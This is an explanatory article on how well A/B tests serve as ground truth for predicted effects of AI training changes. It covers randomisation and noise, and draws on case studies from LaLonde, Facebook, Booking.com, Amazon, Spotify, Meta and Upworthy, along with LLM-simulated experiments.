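# A/B tests as ground truth for predicted effects of training changes on AI models

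## What an A/B test measures and what a prediction about training claims

An A/B test randomly assigns users of a live product to one of two versions and compares what happens in the two groups. It is also called an online controlled experiment, and each group, together with the version it receives, is called an arm. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that firms including Airbnb, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Netflix have put large resources into such tests over the past two decades. *A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023), a review of 141 studies, describes the usual procedure. Experimenters first set a hypothesis, a sample of users, a duration and the metrics. Typical metrics are the click-through rate, the number of clicks and the number of sessions. The experimenters then run both versions at the same time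 and, when the test ends, apply a statistical test to the difference.

Companies that build AI models can run the same kind of test with a different model in each arm. Often the models differ because someone changed the training, for example by using new data, a different objective or another method. Such a change is a training intervention, and whoever makes it has some prediction, stated or not, of how it will affect the model. An A/B test seems like a natural source of ground truth for that prediction, meaning a result to score it against. How good a source it is depends on how closely the quantity the test measures matches the one the prediction is about.

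### Potential outcomes and random assignment

The theory of A/B tests defines two numbers for every user, which statisticians call potential outcomes. Y(A) represents what the user would do with version A, and Y(B) represents what the same user would do with version B. For example, the number could be 1 if the user renews a subscription at the end of the month and 0 if not. Jerzy Neyman first used this notation in 1923, according to Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The effect of B on that user is Y(B) − Y(A). Nobody can observe this effect, because a user gets only one version at a time. Paul Holland called this difficulty the "fundamental problem of causal inference", as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes.

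Experimenters can still estimate an average. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(B) − Y(A) over all users, or the mean difference in outcome if everyone received version B instead of version A. The observed data contain Y(B) only for the users in arm B and Y(A) only for those in arm A, and the gap between the two observed means splits into two parts:

(mean of Y(B) in arm B) − (mean of Y(A) in arm A)
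= (mean of Y(B) − Y(A) in arm B) + (mean of Y(A) in arm B − mean of Y(A) in arm A)

The part before the plus sign is the effect on the users who got B. The part after it is selection bias, the gap that would have existed between the two groups even if everybody had stayed on A.

Selection bias can be large. Suppose a company lets its subscribers choose whether to try a new model. Half of them are enthusiasts, who renew 30% of the time whichever model they have, and the other half renew 10% of the time. If 80% of the enthusiasts and 20% of the others pick the new model, its users will renew at a rate of 26% and everyone else at 14%. The new model appears to raise the renewal rate by 12 percentage points, even though it has no effect. If the company assigns models by coin toss instead, each arm gets about the same share of enthusiasts and both renew at about 20%.

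Random assignment works because a coin toss is unrelated to how loyal or busy a user is. On average over many possible assignments, the selection bias is zero and the users in arm B have the same mean treatment effect as everyone else, so the observed difference equals the average treatment effect apart from chance. The experimenter doesn't need to know which traits matter or measure any of them. *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing* (2017) describes the difference in means as an unbiased estimator whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of users.

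The argument rests on two assumptions, which Donald Rubin combined in 1980 as the "stable unit treatment value assumption". The first, no interference, is that a user's outcome does not depend on which version other users received. It can fail with infectious diseases, in social networks, and with AI products, for instance when both arms supply data to the same learning system. The second is that each arm holds a single, well-defined version. If a company updates the model in arm B halfway through the month, or sends some of that arm's users to a smaller model at busy hours, the arm contains several treatments, and the measured average describes only that mixture. Random variation in a chatbot's replies is harmless as long as every user in the arm gets the same model with the same settings.

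### How large the error is

Even a fair coin will put slightly more loyal users in one arm than in the other. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. When the outcome is yes or no, with a rate of pA among nA users in one arm and pB among nB users in the other, the standard error of the difference is

√[ pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB ]

With a base rate of 10% and 100,000 users per arm, each of the two terms is 0.1 × 0.9 / 100,000 = 0.0000009. Their sum is 0.0000018, and its square root is about 0.0013, or 0.13 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far, 0.26 points, on either side of the estimate.

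Suppose someone correctly predicts that a training change will lift renewals by 0.2 points, from 10% to 10.2%. A test of this size will find a statistically significant difference only about 32% of the time. If the observed difference is also 0.2 points, the confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.46 points, so the data are also consistent with predictions of no effect or twice the effect.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many users. *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (Auer, Ros and colleagues, 2021), a review of 128 papers, gives an approximate formula for the number of users needed for a 90% chance of detecting an effect. The formula is (4rs/Δ)², where r is the number of groups, s the standard deviation of the outcome and Δ the effect. With two groups, a standard deviation of 0.3 and an effect of 0.002, it gives 1.44 million users. This estimate is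 cautious, but a direct calculation still gives a little under half a million users per arm, nearly five times the size of the test in the example. An uneven split increases the standard error, because the smaller arm contributes most of it. Dividing the same 200,000 users 90 to 10 would raise the standard error from 0.13 to 0.22 points.

### Four links between training and users

With enough users, then, an A/B test gives an accurate estimate of the average effect of one version against another. In an AI product the version is a checkpoint, the particular set of model weights that a training run produced. A prediction about training usually starts further back than the checkpoint and often reaches further forward than the test. Four links lie along the way:

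1. From the training change to the checkpoint. The same recipe can produce somewhat different weights from one run to the next.
2. From the checkpoint to behaviour. What the model does depends on the prompts that people give it, on any standing instructions from the company and on the settings with which the company runs it.
3. From behaviour to user outcomes. A more accurate or more flattering answer may or may not bring a user back the next day.
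4. From the users in the test to other people and other dates.

An ordinary A/B test randomly assigns users to checkpoints that the company has already trained, in many cases only once each. It therefore gives strong evidence about the difference in outcomes between those two checkpoints for those users. It does not randomise the training change, so if the new checkpoint also had a later data cut-off or a longer training run, the test alone cannot show which of the differences produced the effect. Adding users makes the estimate of the gap between the checkpoints more precise, but it does not separate these causes or show whether repeating the training runs would produce the same gap.

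None of this matters much for a launch decision, because the company wants to know whether to replace one checkpoint with another and has tested those two checkpoints. It matters when somebody reads the result as a fact about the training method and wants to apply that method to the next model.

Many predictions about training concern a capability, meaning what a model can do with suitable prompts, the right tools and enough attempts. For example, the claim that more computer code in the training data will improve mathematical reasoning is about the model's behaviour, not how users will respond to it. An offline evaluation, which scores the model on stored data or test questions without live users, is the natural way to check such a claim. Renewals, clicks and sessions are product outcomes, and they can change independently of capability. If few users ever bring a hard mathematical problem,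 a large gain in mathematical skill will not change the renewal rate. A faster or friendlier model may raise renewals with no new skill at all. So an A/B test of product outcomes neither confirms nor refutes a predicted gain in capability.

The difference between what an A/B test measures and what a prediction claims matters most for rare and harmful behaviour. Suppose one user in 100,000 gets dangerous instructions out of a model. An arm of 100,000 users will contain about one such case, or about two if its checkpoint gives out the instructions twice as often. A test of that size cannot tell the two checkpoints apart. Researchers who deliberately tried to extract the instructions could find the difference in an afternoon.

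### LaLonde and the job-training trial

The idea of using a randomised trial to judge other ways of estimating a causal effect is forty years old and comes from research on job training. In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration offered disadvantaged Americans a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, in small crews with a counsellor. Its participants were women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. Unlike most such programmes, it assigned places to qualified applicants at random, so it had a true control group.

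LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, first used the experiment to estimate the programme's effect. The programme raised the women's annual earnings in 1979 by $851 and the men's in 1978 by $886, in 1982 dollars. He then replaced the control group with people from two national data sets, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and a file that matched the Current Population Survey to Social Security records (CPS), and applied the standard statistical adjustments of the day, as an economist without an experiment would have done. If the adjustments worked, the new estimates should have matched the experimental ones to within sampling error.

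They mostly did not. The estimates for the men, against the broadest comparison group from each data set, were these:

| Method | Randomised controls | PSID group | CPS group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth, 1975–78 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| All observed variables and earlier earnings | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |
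| Two-step correction for self-selection | $899 | −$1,333 | −$22 |

The choice of method made little difference with randomised controls, but without them it changed even the sign of the estimate. The errors in the upper rows are huge because the men in the programme had earned about $3,000 in 1975, before it began, while those in the PSID group had earned about $19,000. Most of the measured "effect" was the selection bias in the formula above. The estimates from earnings growth look much better, but LaLonde doubted that an economist would have chosen to report them. The participants' earnings had dipped just before they joined and would probably have recovered anyway, which breaks the assumption behind that method. Without the trial, nobody would have had good grounds for choosing the row that came closest to the trial's result.

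An estimate can fit past data well, pass the diagnostic tests economists used to catch bad estimates, and still get the causal effect wrong. In one comparison, LaLonde used a group of women from the PSID whose characteristics and earlier earnings closely matched those of the participants. The resulting estimate passed the same diagnostic tests as the experimental one, but it was roughly three and a half times the true effect, about $2,100 too high. LaLonde concluded that evaluations without experiments "may contain large and unknown biases".

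Later economists found this too harsh, at least for a while. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes how Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba in 1999 reanalysed the subset of men who also had earnings records for 1974, for whom the experimental benchmark was $1,794. They compared participants only with people who had a similar estimated probability of taking part, and came close to the benchmark. When Imbens and Xu reran the analysis with modern methods, most of the methods gave similar estimates once the groups overlapped properly. But the same methods also estimated a large negative effect of the programme on earnings in 1975, before it had started, and they missed the benchmark on LaLonde's original sample of men. Imbens and Xu describe the combination of Dehejia and Wahba's subset with the CPS group as an apparent outlier in how well it recovers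 the experimental result. Even there, the non-experimental data got the overall average about right but put the effect for different types of participant between −$5,667 and $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data.

The trial had weaknesses as a benchmark too. The standard error on the men's $886 was $476, so the experiment could not by itself exclude an effect of zero. About 30% of the participants scheduled for an interview after 27 months did not complete it. The errors of $9,000 and $16,000 are far too large for such noise to explain, but a miss of a few hundred dollars would not be evidence for or against a method.

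### Hundreds of experiments at Facebook

LaLonde had one trial and two benchmarks, but an online platform can supply hundreds of trials. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 advertising experiments that ran on Facebook in the United States and began between November 2019 and March 2020. Moakler worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company. In each experiment, Facebook had randomly split an advertiser's target audience into a test group that could see the advertisement and a control group that could not. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered about 7.3 million users. Many advertisers tracked several outcomes, such as page views and purchases, so the experiments gave 1,673 benchmark results.

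For the non-experimental estimates, the three researchers discarded the control groups. In a typical test group, 77% of users had seen the advertisement and 23% had not, and the researchers compared the two, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. This comparison is biased because people who see an advertisement spend more time online and because Facebook's delivery system selects users who seem likely to respond. The researchers tried two methods to remove the bias, with more than 5,000 facts about each user available, including Facebook's own estimate of how likely that user was to act on the advertisement. Propensity score matching compares users who had a similar estimated chance of seeing the advertisement. Double machine learning uses flexible models to predict both exposure and purchase, and corrects for the errors those models introduce.

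They expressed the results as lift, the percentage by which advertising raised the rate of an action among the people who saw it:

| Outcome | Experiment, median lift | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

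Double machine learning differed from the experiment by more than chance in about 75% of the 1,673 cases, and matching did in about 89%. Both methods usually improved on a raw comparison of exposed and unexposed users, but their errors were still larger than the effects. For purchases and other late steps, the median gap between double machine learning and the experiment was 57 percentage points, while the median lift was 5%. Gordon and colleagues regard this as more of a "data problem" than a "model problem", because Facebook did not keep the details of each advertising auction that would have explained who saw which ads.

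The sample includes only large experiments by advertisers who had chosen to experiment, and the researchers caution that their results do not measure the effect of advertising at other times. These estimates also differ from a forecast about training because they use data from after the event. The procedure in both studies still applies to forecasts: the estimate is made without the randomised result and then compared with it. Economists with good earnings data and Facebook researchers with 5,000 variables per person made large mistakes in much the same way, and anyone who judges a new model by watching the users who chose to adopt it risks doing the same.

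### What a held-out ground truth requires

A held-out result is one that the predictor (a person, a formula or another AI model) could not have seen or been tuned on. An A/B test provides a useful held-out result only if four conditions hold.

The predictor must not know the result of the test, which is hard to ensure once the result is published. LaLonde's benchmarks have been in print since 1986, and the men's data have become a standard set for teaching and testing, so everyone who has since tried a new method on them has known which number it should produce. If the predictor is a language model, published A/B test results may also have been in its training data. The best protection is to write the prediction down before the test begins.

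The test must also measure what the prediction is about. The exact quantity that a study or prediction concerns is its estimand, and two estimands can sound alike but differ in size. Facebook's experiments can give the average effect on everyone in the test group or only on those who saw the advertisement. If 77% of the group saw it, an effect of 1 point per user who saw the advertisement is an effect of 0.77 points per user in the group, so a forecaster who correctly predicted one would be marked wrong if scored against the other. The mismatches between a capability and a product outcome, and between a training method and a single checkpoint, are larger, and no conversion factor exists for either.

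The error in the result must also be known, and it must be small compared with the effects the predictor is trying to tell apart, because noise in the measured effects limits how well any predictor can score. Suppose the true effects of different training changes vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and each A/B test has the standard error of 0.13 points worked out above. The true effects then account for only 0.01/(0.01 + 0.018), or about 36%, of the variation in the measured effects. Even a perfect predictor would score no higher than that, and someone who didn't know the standard error might conclude that the predictor was mediocre.

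Finally, there must be enough independent interventions. One test can show that a prediction was wrong, but one correct prediction is weak evidence of skill. Coin flips would get the direction of the effect right in at least 7 of 10 tests 17% of the time, but in at least 70 of 100 tests only about 1 time in 25,000. These odds assume that the tests are independent. The 1,673 results from Facebook came from 663 experiments, and outcomes within an experiment are correlated because they come from the same users. Similarly, ten metrics from a comparison of two checkpoints still count as one training intervention.

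Research on advertising gives a sense of how many A/B tests are needed to train a model that predicts their results. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, used 2,226 Meta experiments as labelled examples and trained a model to predict the effects of campaigns it had not seen. Its predictions explained 37% of the variation in effects between campaigns when it was trained on 50 experiments, 72% with 400, and 81% with 1,600. The share explained fell by 21 percentage points when the model had to predict for a year missing from its training data. The task was also easier than forecasting the effect of a training change, because the model could use facts known only after a campaign had ended, such as how many people had clicked. A company that A/B tested five new training methods a year would need ten years to collect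 50 results.

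## Offline gains and A/B results at Booking.com

When developers replace one machine-learning model with another, they predict that the model with the better offline score will also do more for the business. Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, tested this prediction on 23 replacements at the online travel agency Booking.com and found almost no relationship between offline gains and A/B results. The company was running more than 480 models by 2024, according to InfoQ (2026), and began to use AI agents in 2025, but anyone who compares offline scores with A/B results today still faces the same statistical problems.

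### How Booking.com built and tested its models

The roughly 150 models were used for small tasks on the website. Some predicted whether a customer was planning a family trip or would accept other dates. Others summarised reviews, marked good-value rooms or chose background images and font sizes. A team began by turning a business idea into something a model could learn to predict. Motohashi's (2019) slides on the study, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, give the example of flexible dates. A model can predict how many other dates a customer is considering or the probability that the customer will change dates, and each version needs its own training data.

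The team then scored the model on data it had not seen in training. For classifiers, the score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a family trip, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For rankers, it was the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across lists of 1 divided by the position of the first correct item. If the hotel a customer wanted was first in one list, second in another and fourth in a third, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58.

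The A/B test came last. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) reports that Booking.com validated all of its models with randomised experiments, which measured business outcomes such as conversion (the share of visitors who book), cancellations and customer-service tickets. When a new model competed with an old one, the company counted only the users for whom the two models disagreed, since everyone else would see the same page in either arm. In Motohashi's example, the old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one corrects half of the old model's errors but gets another 5% of cases wrong, so the two disagree on only about 15% of users. An effect of 1 percentage point on those users is 0.15 points across all users. Leaving out the other 85% makes the effect 6.7 times larger and the standard error only 2.6 times larger, so the test becomes about 2.6 times as sensitive.

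Some tests included an extra group for whom the website did not run the model, which showed how much harm came from waiting for the model's answer. A blog summary with the same title as the study, *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), reports that an artificial delay of about 30% lowered conversion by about 0.5%. A more accurate model could therefore lose an A/B test because it was slower.

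Each of the 23 comparisons was between a model that had already proved its value in an A/B test and a proposed replacement. Bernardi and colleagues plotted the relative change in the offline score against the relative change in the business metric. Most of the replacements had better offline scores, but the size of the offline gain had no visible relationship to the size of the business gain. Data Science Central's *Surprise*, another account of the study, gives the correlation between the two changes as −0.1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Machine-learning projects at Booking.com still tended to bring higher returns than other successful projects.

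However, a correlation from 23 pairs is imprecise. Its confidence interval is usually calculated by converting the correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n pairs, or 0.224 here. For the observed correlation of −0.1, converting back from z gives a 95% interval of about −0.49 to 0.33 and a 90% interval of about −0.44 to 0.26. Narrowing the 95% interval to ±0.1 around the estimate would take about 385 comparisons.

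### Why a better score might not help

Bernardi and colleagues thought many of the products might have been close to saturation, with little value left to gain after years of improvements. As models improve, their predictions also differ from each other less often, which leaves fewer users on whom to measure a difference. Under either explanation, offline gains could still correctly predict the direction of the effects, but the effects would be too small for an A/B test to measure well.

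The researchers also suggested why offline gains might not carry over to A/B tests. One reason, which they compared to the "uncanny valley", is that customers may find a very accurate prediction unsettling. Another is that a model can only learn to predict something measurable, such as clicks, which may be a poor surrogate for bookings. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one being viewed. Customers clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but had trouble choosing and booked less.

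A later test at the retailer OTTO shows that the same offline gain can improve some business metrics and worsen others. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) describes an A/B test with five arms of about 5.3 million impressions each. Arms with higher recall, an offline measure of how many relevant items appear among the top 20 recommendations, got more clicks but had a lower conversion rate. Trading some of another offline metric for higher recall still led to more units sold. The test's p-values are based on millions of impressions, but its five arms provide only five data points on how offline scores relate to online results across models.

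### The ceiling that noise sets

Nobody can compare an offline gain with the true effect of a new model, only with an A/B estimate of it. Let τ be the true effect in one test and d = τ + e the estimate, where e is chance error with standard error s. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true effects across many tests. Since e is unrelated to τ, the variance of the estimates is σ² + s². Now take a perfect predictor, which always gives τ. Its covariance with d is σ², so its correlation with d is

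σ² / [σ × √(σ² + s²)] = √[σ² / (σ² + s²)]

When σ = s, this ceiling is √½, or about 0.71. In the earlier example, where true effects accounted for 36% of the variation in measured effects, it is 0.60. If a predictor's correlation with the true effects is only 0.5, its correlation with the measured effects will be about half the ceiling, or 0.35 when σ = s.

The table gives the ceiling for different amounts of noise, and how often a perfect predictor would match the sign of the A/B estimate if the true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero. The last column divides 0.33, the upper end of Booking.com's 95% interval, by the ceiling to give the strongest link between offline gains and true effects that the data would still allow.

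| σ divided by s | Highest expected correlation | Sign matches | Strongest true correlation consistent with Booking.com's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 85% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 75% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 65% | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 58% | no limit |

If the true effects were large compared with the noise, the study rules out all but a fairly weak link between offline gains and true effects. If they were half the size of the noise, offline gains could have predicted them well and still produced a correlation near zero in 23 tests. Saturation makes the second case more plausible because it shrinks the true effects.

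The offline side of the comparison also weakens the correlation. Offline scores contain random error too. The study put AUC and mean reciprocal rank on the same axis, although a 1% gain in one need not be equivalent to a 1% gain in the other. Companies also mostly test models that have done well offline. Suppose offline scores would correlate at 0.5 with A/B results if every candidate were tested. If only the better-scoring half is tested, the correlation among those models will be about 0.33.

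Amazon's researchers got a very different result with a more sensitive kind of experiment. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of product-search models by interleaving, which merges the results of two models into one list for the same user. The difference in purchases was statistically significant for 101 of the pairs, so noise was a minor problem. The best offline metrics agreed with the experiment on which model was better in 94% of all pairs and 97% of the significant ones.

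That is impressive, but these were the best of 36 metrics. The best ones used actual purchases, and those that used an estimated probability of purchase instead were right for only 62–75% of all pairs. The best metrics were also very close to the online outcome, the number of products bought, whereas a Booking.com model that detects family trips is several steps away from a booking. Interleaving also has a different estimand from an A/B test. It shows which model's results people buy from when they see both, and total sales might change less if everyone saw results from only one. Still, Amazon's result is good evidence that offline scores are not always a poor guide.

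### The winner's curse and shared noise

So far noise has only made predictors look worse than they are. It can mislead in other ways when people select results or reuse the same users.

A company that launches the versions with the best A/B results will tend to pick ones whose estimates were too high by chance, so their true effects are smaller on average than the estimates. This is the winner's curse. If the true effects follow a bell curve around zero, the best guess at a true effect is the estimate multiplied by σ²/(σ² + s²), where σ is the standard deviation of the true effects and s is the standard error of the estimate. This correction is called shrinkage. With σ = 0.1 and s = 0.13 percentage points, the multiplier is about 0.36, so an observed lift of 0.26 points, just large enough to be statistically significant, shrinks to 0.09. A prediction of 0.09 would have been very good, but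 compared with the announced 0.26 it would seem to miss two thirds of the effect. Scoring predictions on every test, including the failures, avoids this problem. The raw estimates then need no shrinkage because their errors average out.

The winner's curse also affects offline scores. If a team trains 20 equally good variants and keeps the one with the best score on a test set, that score will overstate the variant's quality by about 1.9 standard errors on average. Scoring the chosen variant again on fresh data removes the bias.

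Noise can also push a correlation up. Suppose a company cannot wait a year to measure retention, so it uses first-week activity in the same A/B test as a surrogate, and looks at past tests to see whether the effects on the two metrics go together. Both estimates come from the same people. If arm B happened to get more enthusiasts, its activity and its retention will both look better, whatever the new version did. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, a paper from Netflix, give the size of the problem. For tests with n users split evenly between two arms, on average

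covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance of the two metrics among users within an arm

Adding more tests does not remove the last term, because that term depends on the number of users in each test. Suppose the true effects on activity and retention are uncorrelated, but their chance errors have a correlation of 0.8. If σ = s for both metrics, the estimated effects will have a correlation of 0.4. If σ is half of s, the correlation rises to 0.64, so the surrogate looks better as the tests become less informative.

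One solution Bibaut and colleagues propose is a jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time. It multiplies each user's contribution to one metric by the effect on the other metric, estimated from everyone else in the test. Different users have independent errors, so the shared noise drops out. A cruder alternative is to split the users at random and measure the surrogate in one half and the outcome in the other.

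*Continuous Attribution of Episodical Outcomes for More Efficient and Targeted Online Measurement* (2022) reports a 97% correlation between bookings and a less noisy surrogate across 31 experiments at Airbnb. Both metrics came from the same experiments, so shared noise may account for part of the agreement. Booking.com's offline scores don't have this problem because they came from stored data. A forecast about a training change also avoids it if the forecast is made before the A/B test, but not if it uses data from the test's first week.

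### Offline scores for language models

Companies that build on language models have a newer kind of offline score, in which a second language model judges outputs for qualities such as relevance or tone. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends using these judges to discard weak candidates before an A/B test, then comparing their scores with the test results to improve the judges. About 12% of Spotify's A/B tests end in a shipped positive result, although the company learns something useful from around 64%. Teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary metrics, such as session length, crash rates or retention. Spotify says no offline evaluation had flagged those problems.

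With a success rate of 12%, predicting that no test will produce a shipped win is right 88% of the time, so a judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without comparing it with that figure. The rollbacks also show that a forecast of the main metric is not enough to predict a launch. A judge may correctly predict that the new recommendations are more relevant but miss the extra crashes.

Under Spotify's arrangement, if candidates with low scores never reach an A/B test, nobody can find out whether the judge was wrong about them. A/B testing a small random sample of the rejected candidates would help, at least where they pose no risk to users.

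Published comparisons of offline scores with A/B results for language models are recent, and their findings conflict. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) covers two phases of development of models that suggest changes to a programmer's code. Rejections in an offline test called pseudo-online evaluation had rank correlations of 0.38 and 0.62 with dismissals by real users in the two phases. For the ratio of acceptances to rejections, the correlations were −0.71 and −0.45, also in the expected direction. But the relationship between another offline measure, a count of no-edit cases, and an online metric changed sign from one phase to the next. Because some of the many pairs of metrics will match by chance, the paper adjusts its p-values. It presents the results as hypotheses about particular outcomes, "rather than a validated offline ranking of online performance".

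*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much closer match at Meta. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would receive a heart emoji, then used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with their heart emoji rates in past A/B tests. Even with only ten points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the match is clearly closer than at Booking.com. The most likely reason is that the offline score and the A/B test measured the same narrow outcome. Han and colleagues warn that slow outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict. They also already had the A/B results when they made the comparison, so it was a backtest rather than a forecast.

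*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025) shows that personalisation can lead the same model to answer a benchmark question markedly differently in a logged-in user's session than in a blank one. An offline evaluation that uses blank sessions may therefore score behaviour that users in the A/B test never see.

### Scoring a predictor across many tests

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a framework for evaluating conversational AI, offers one way to record predictions in advance. Before any user in a test sees the new version, the team fixes the formula that turns offline scores into predicted effects. For each test, the team then stores the predicted effect and the A/B result, with an interval for each. Every test with a prediction should count, whether or not the company launched the new version.

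The direction of an effect is the easiest part to check. The scorer calculates how often the predicted sign matches the sign of the A/B estimate and compares that share with what a perfect predictor would get, which is 75% when σ = s. Leaving out tests without a significant result raises the share, as it did at Amazon, but it also removes the small effects that are hardest to predict. If most changes help, the predictor should also have to beat a baseline that always predicts "positive".

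For size, the natural measure is the squared error, (d − p)², where p is the prediction and d is the A/B estimate. A forecast of no effect has a squared error of d². The predictor's advantage over that forecast in one test is

d² − (d − p)² = 2pd − p²

If the prediction was 0.1 points and the result was 0.15, the advantage is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. A prediction of 0.4 for the same test has an advantage of 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04, so it did worse than a forecast of no effect even though its direction was right. Noise does not bias the average advantage, because an error in d is as likely to raise it as to lower it, but noise does make the average unstable. With σ = 0.1 and s = 0.13, even a perfect predictor needs about 37 tests before its average advantage is twice its standard error, and Booking.com had only 23 comparisons.

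Predictions are well calibrated if they are the right size on average. To check this, the scorer plots the A/B results against the predictions and fits a straight line. A slope near 1 indicates good calibration. A slope of 0.5 means that real differences between changes are half as large as predicted, and that shrinking future predictions would improve them. Noise in the A/B results does not bias the slope, so a predictor can be well calibrated even if its correlation with the results is only 0.3.

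The predictor's stated uncertainty also needs checking. If the predictor gives a standard error u for each prediction, and the A/B result has standard error s, about 95% of results should fall within 1.96 × √(s² + u²) of the predictions. With s = 0.13 and u = 0.05, that is ±0.27 points. Ignoring the noise in the A/B test would shrink the interval to ±0.10 points and make a well-calibrated predictor look overconfident. When the outcome is a count of a few rare events, squared error and bell-curve intervals work poorly, and a score based on the likelihood of the observed count is better.

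## Language models predicting Upworthy's headline tests

Booking.com's 23 comparisons were too few to judge a predictor well. Upworthy, an American media company, ran more than 30,000 A/B tests, which researchers now use to measure how well language models predict people's reactions to a text.

### What Upworthy randomised

Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for each article, often with different images, and the website showed each visitor one of these packages at random. *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) collects every test that ran between 24 January 2013 and 30 April 2015. The archive contains 150,817 packages and about 538 million assignments of a browser session to a package. The outcome is whether the visitor clicked, but only the totals for each package are available, so nobody can tell who clicked or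 whether they read the article. Some packages appeared at the bottom of a page, where not every visitor would have seen them, so the tests measure the effect of placing a package on the page, not of reading it.

Most of the tests were small. According to *LOLA* (2024), a study of more efficient ways to run such experiments, the average package had 3,569 impressions and the average click rate was 1.52%. At these averages, the standard error of the difference between two packages is 0.29 percentage points, so a difference must be about 0.57 points, more than a third of the average click rate, to be statistically significant. The editors also set no sample size in advance. They watched a dashboard and stopped a test when they thought they had seen enough, which tends to end tests while chance is inflating the leading package's click rate.

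### Sample ratio mismatch

A sample ratio mismatch is a gap between the planned and actual split of users that is too large to be due to chance. Checking for one requires only the number of users in each arm. If a test is meant to split 7,000 visitors equally between two headlines, each arm should get about 3,500, with a standard deviation of √(7,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 42. A split of 3,700 to 3,300 is 4.8 standard deviations from the plan, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500,000 tests. Either something interfered with the random assignment or some records are missing. Checking a whole archive requires a strict threshold, because at the usual 5% level about 1,600 of 32,487 sound tests would fail.

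Outside researchers noticed mismatches in the Upworthy data two years after its publication (Matias, 2024). The maintainers' best guess is that the cause was a cache, which stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. It probably stored one version of a page and served it to everybody until the copy expired, then did the same with the next version. In a formal correction in December 2024, Matias and colleagues estimated that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. They advised researchers to treat all tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, the period of the imbalances, as not randomised.

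If a cache serves one headline for an hour and another for the next hour, the two groups of visitors differ in whatever changed between those hours. Upworthy's staff believed the audience could change a lot, for instance when an article about a celebrity spread and brought in that person's fans. The usual standard error is also too small, because the site has in effect assigned a few blocks of time instead of thousands of separate visitors. Equal visitor counts would not prove that a test was sound, because two blocks of time can have the same number of visitors.

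The teams that had published causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of the findings changed materially. As Matias notes, a few thousand tests are unlikely to overturn a result based on about 25,000. The suspect tests are a bigger problem when scoring a predictor test by test, because more than a fifth of the results used for scoring may be unreliable.

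### From simulated clicks to human effects

A company could run an A/B test on a language model instead of on visitors. It would describe a user to the model, show it version A or B at random, record the response and repeat this thousands of times. The difference between the two groups of responses would be a good estimate of B's effect on the model, but random assignment doesn't make that effect equal to B's effect on people. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify (2026), works out when the effect on people can be recovered from such a simulation.

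Persson and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the model's responses have the same distribution as people's, though the simulation would work if they did. They instead treat the simulated response as a surrogate for the human one, which requires two weaker conditions.

Surrogacy means that, among users with the same characteristics and the same simulated response, knowing which version they got does not help predict what they do. Suppose a model predicts a 1% click rate for each of two headlines, but one names a singer whom readers adore and about whom the model has little information. People will click on that headline more often. Surrogacy fails here because the simulated response misses part of the headline's effect.

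Comparability means that a given simulated response corresponds to the same average human response in the new experiment as in the earlier ones. The earlier experiments must also cover the kinds of users and responses in the new one.

If both conditions hold, the model's answers can be on the wrong scale. The researchers take experiments with both human and simulated outcomes and fit a calibration function μ(x, y*), which gives the average human outcome for characteristics x and simulated response y*. They then apply the function to the simulated responses in the new experiment:

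effect on people = (mean of μ in arm B) − (mean of μ in arm A)

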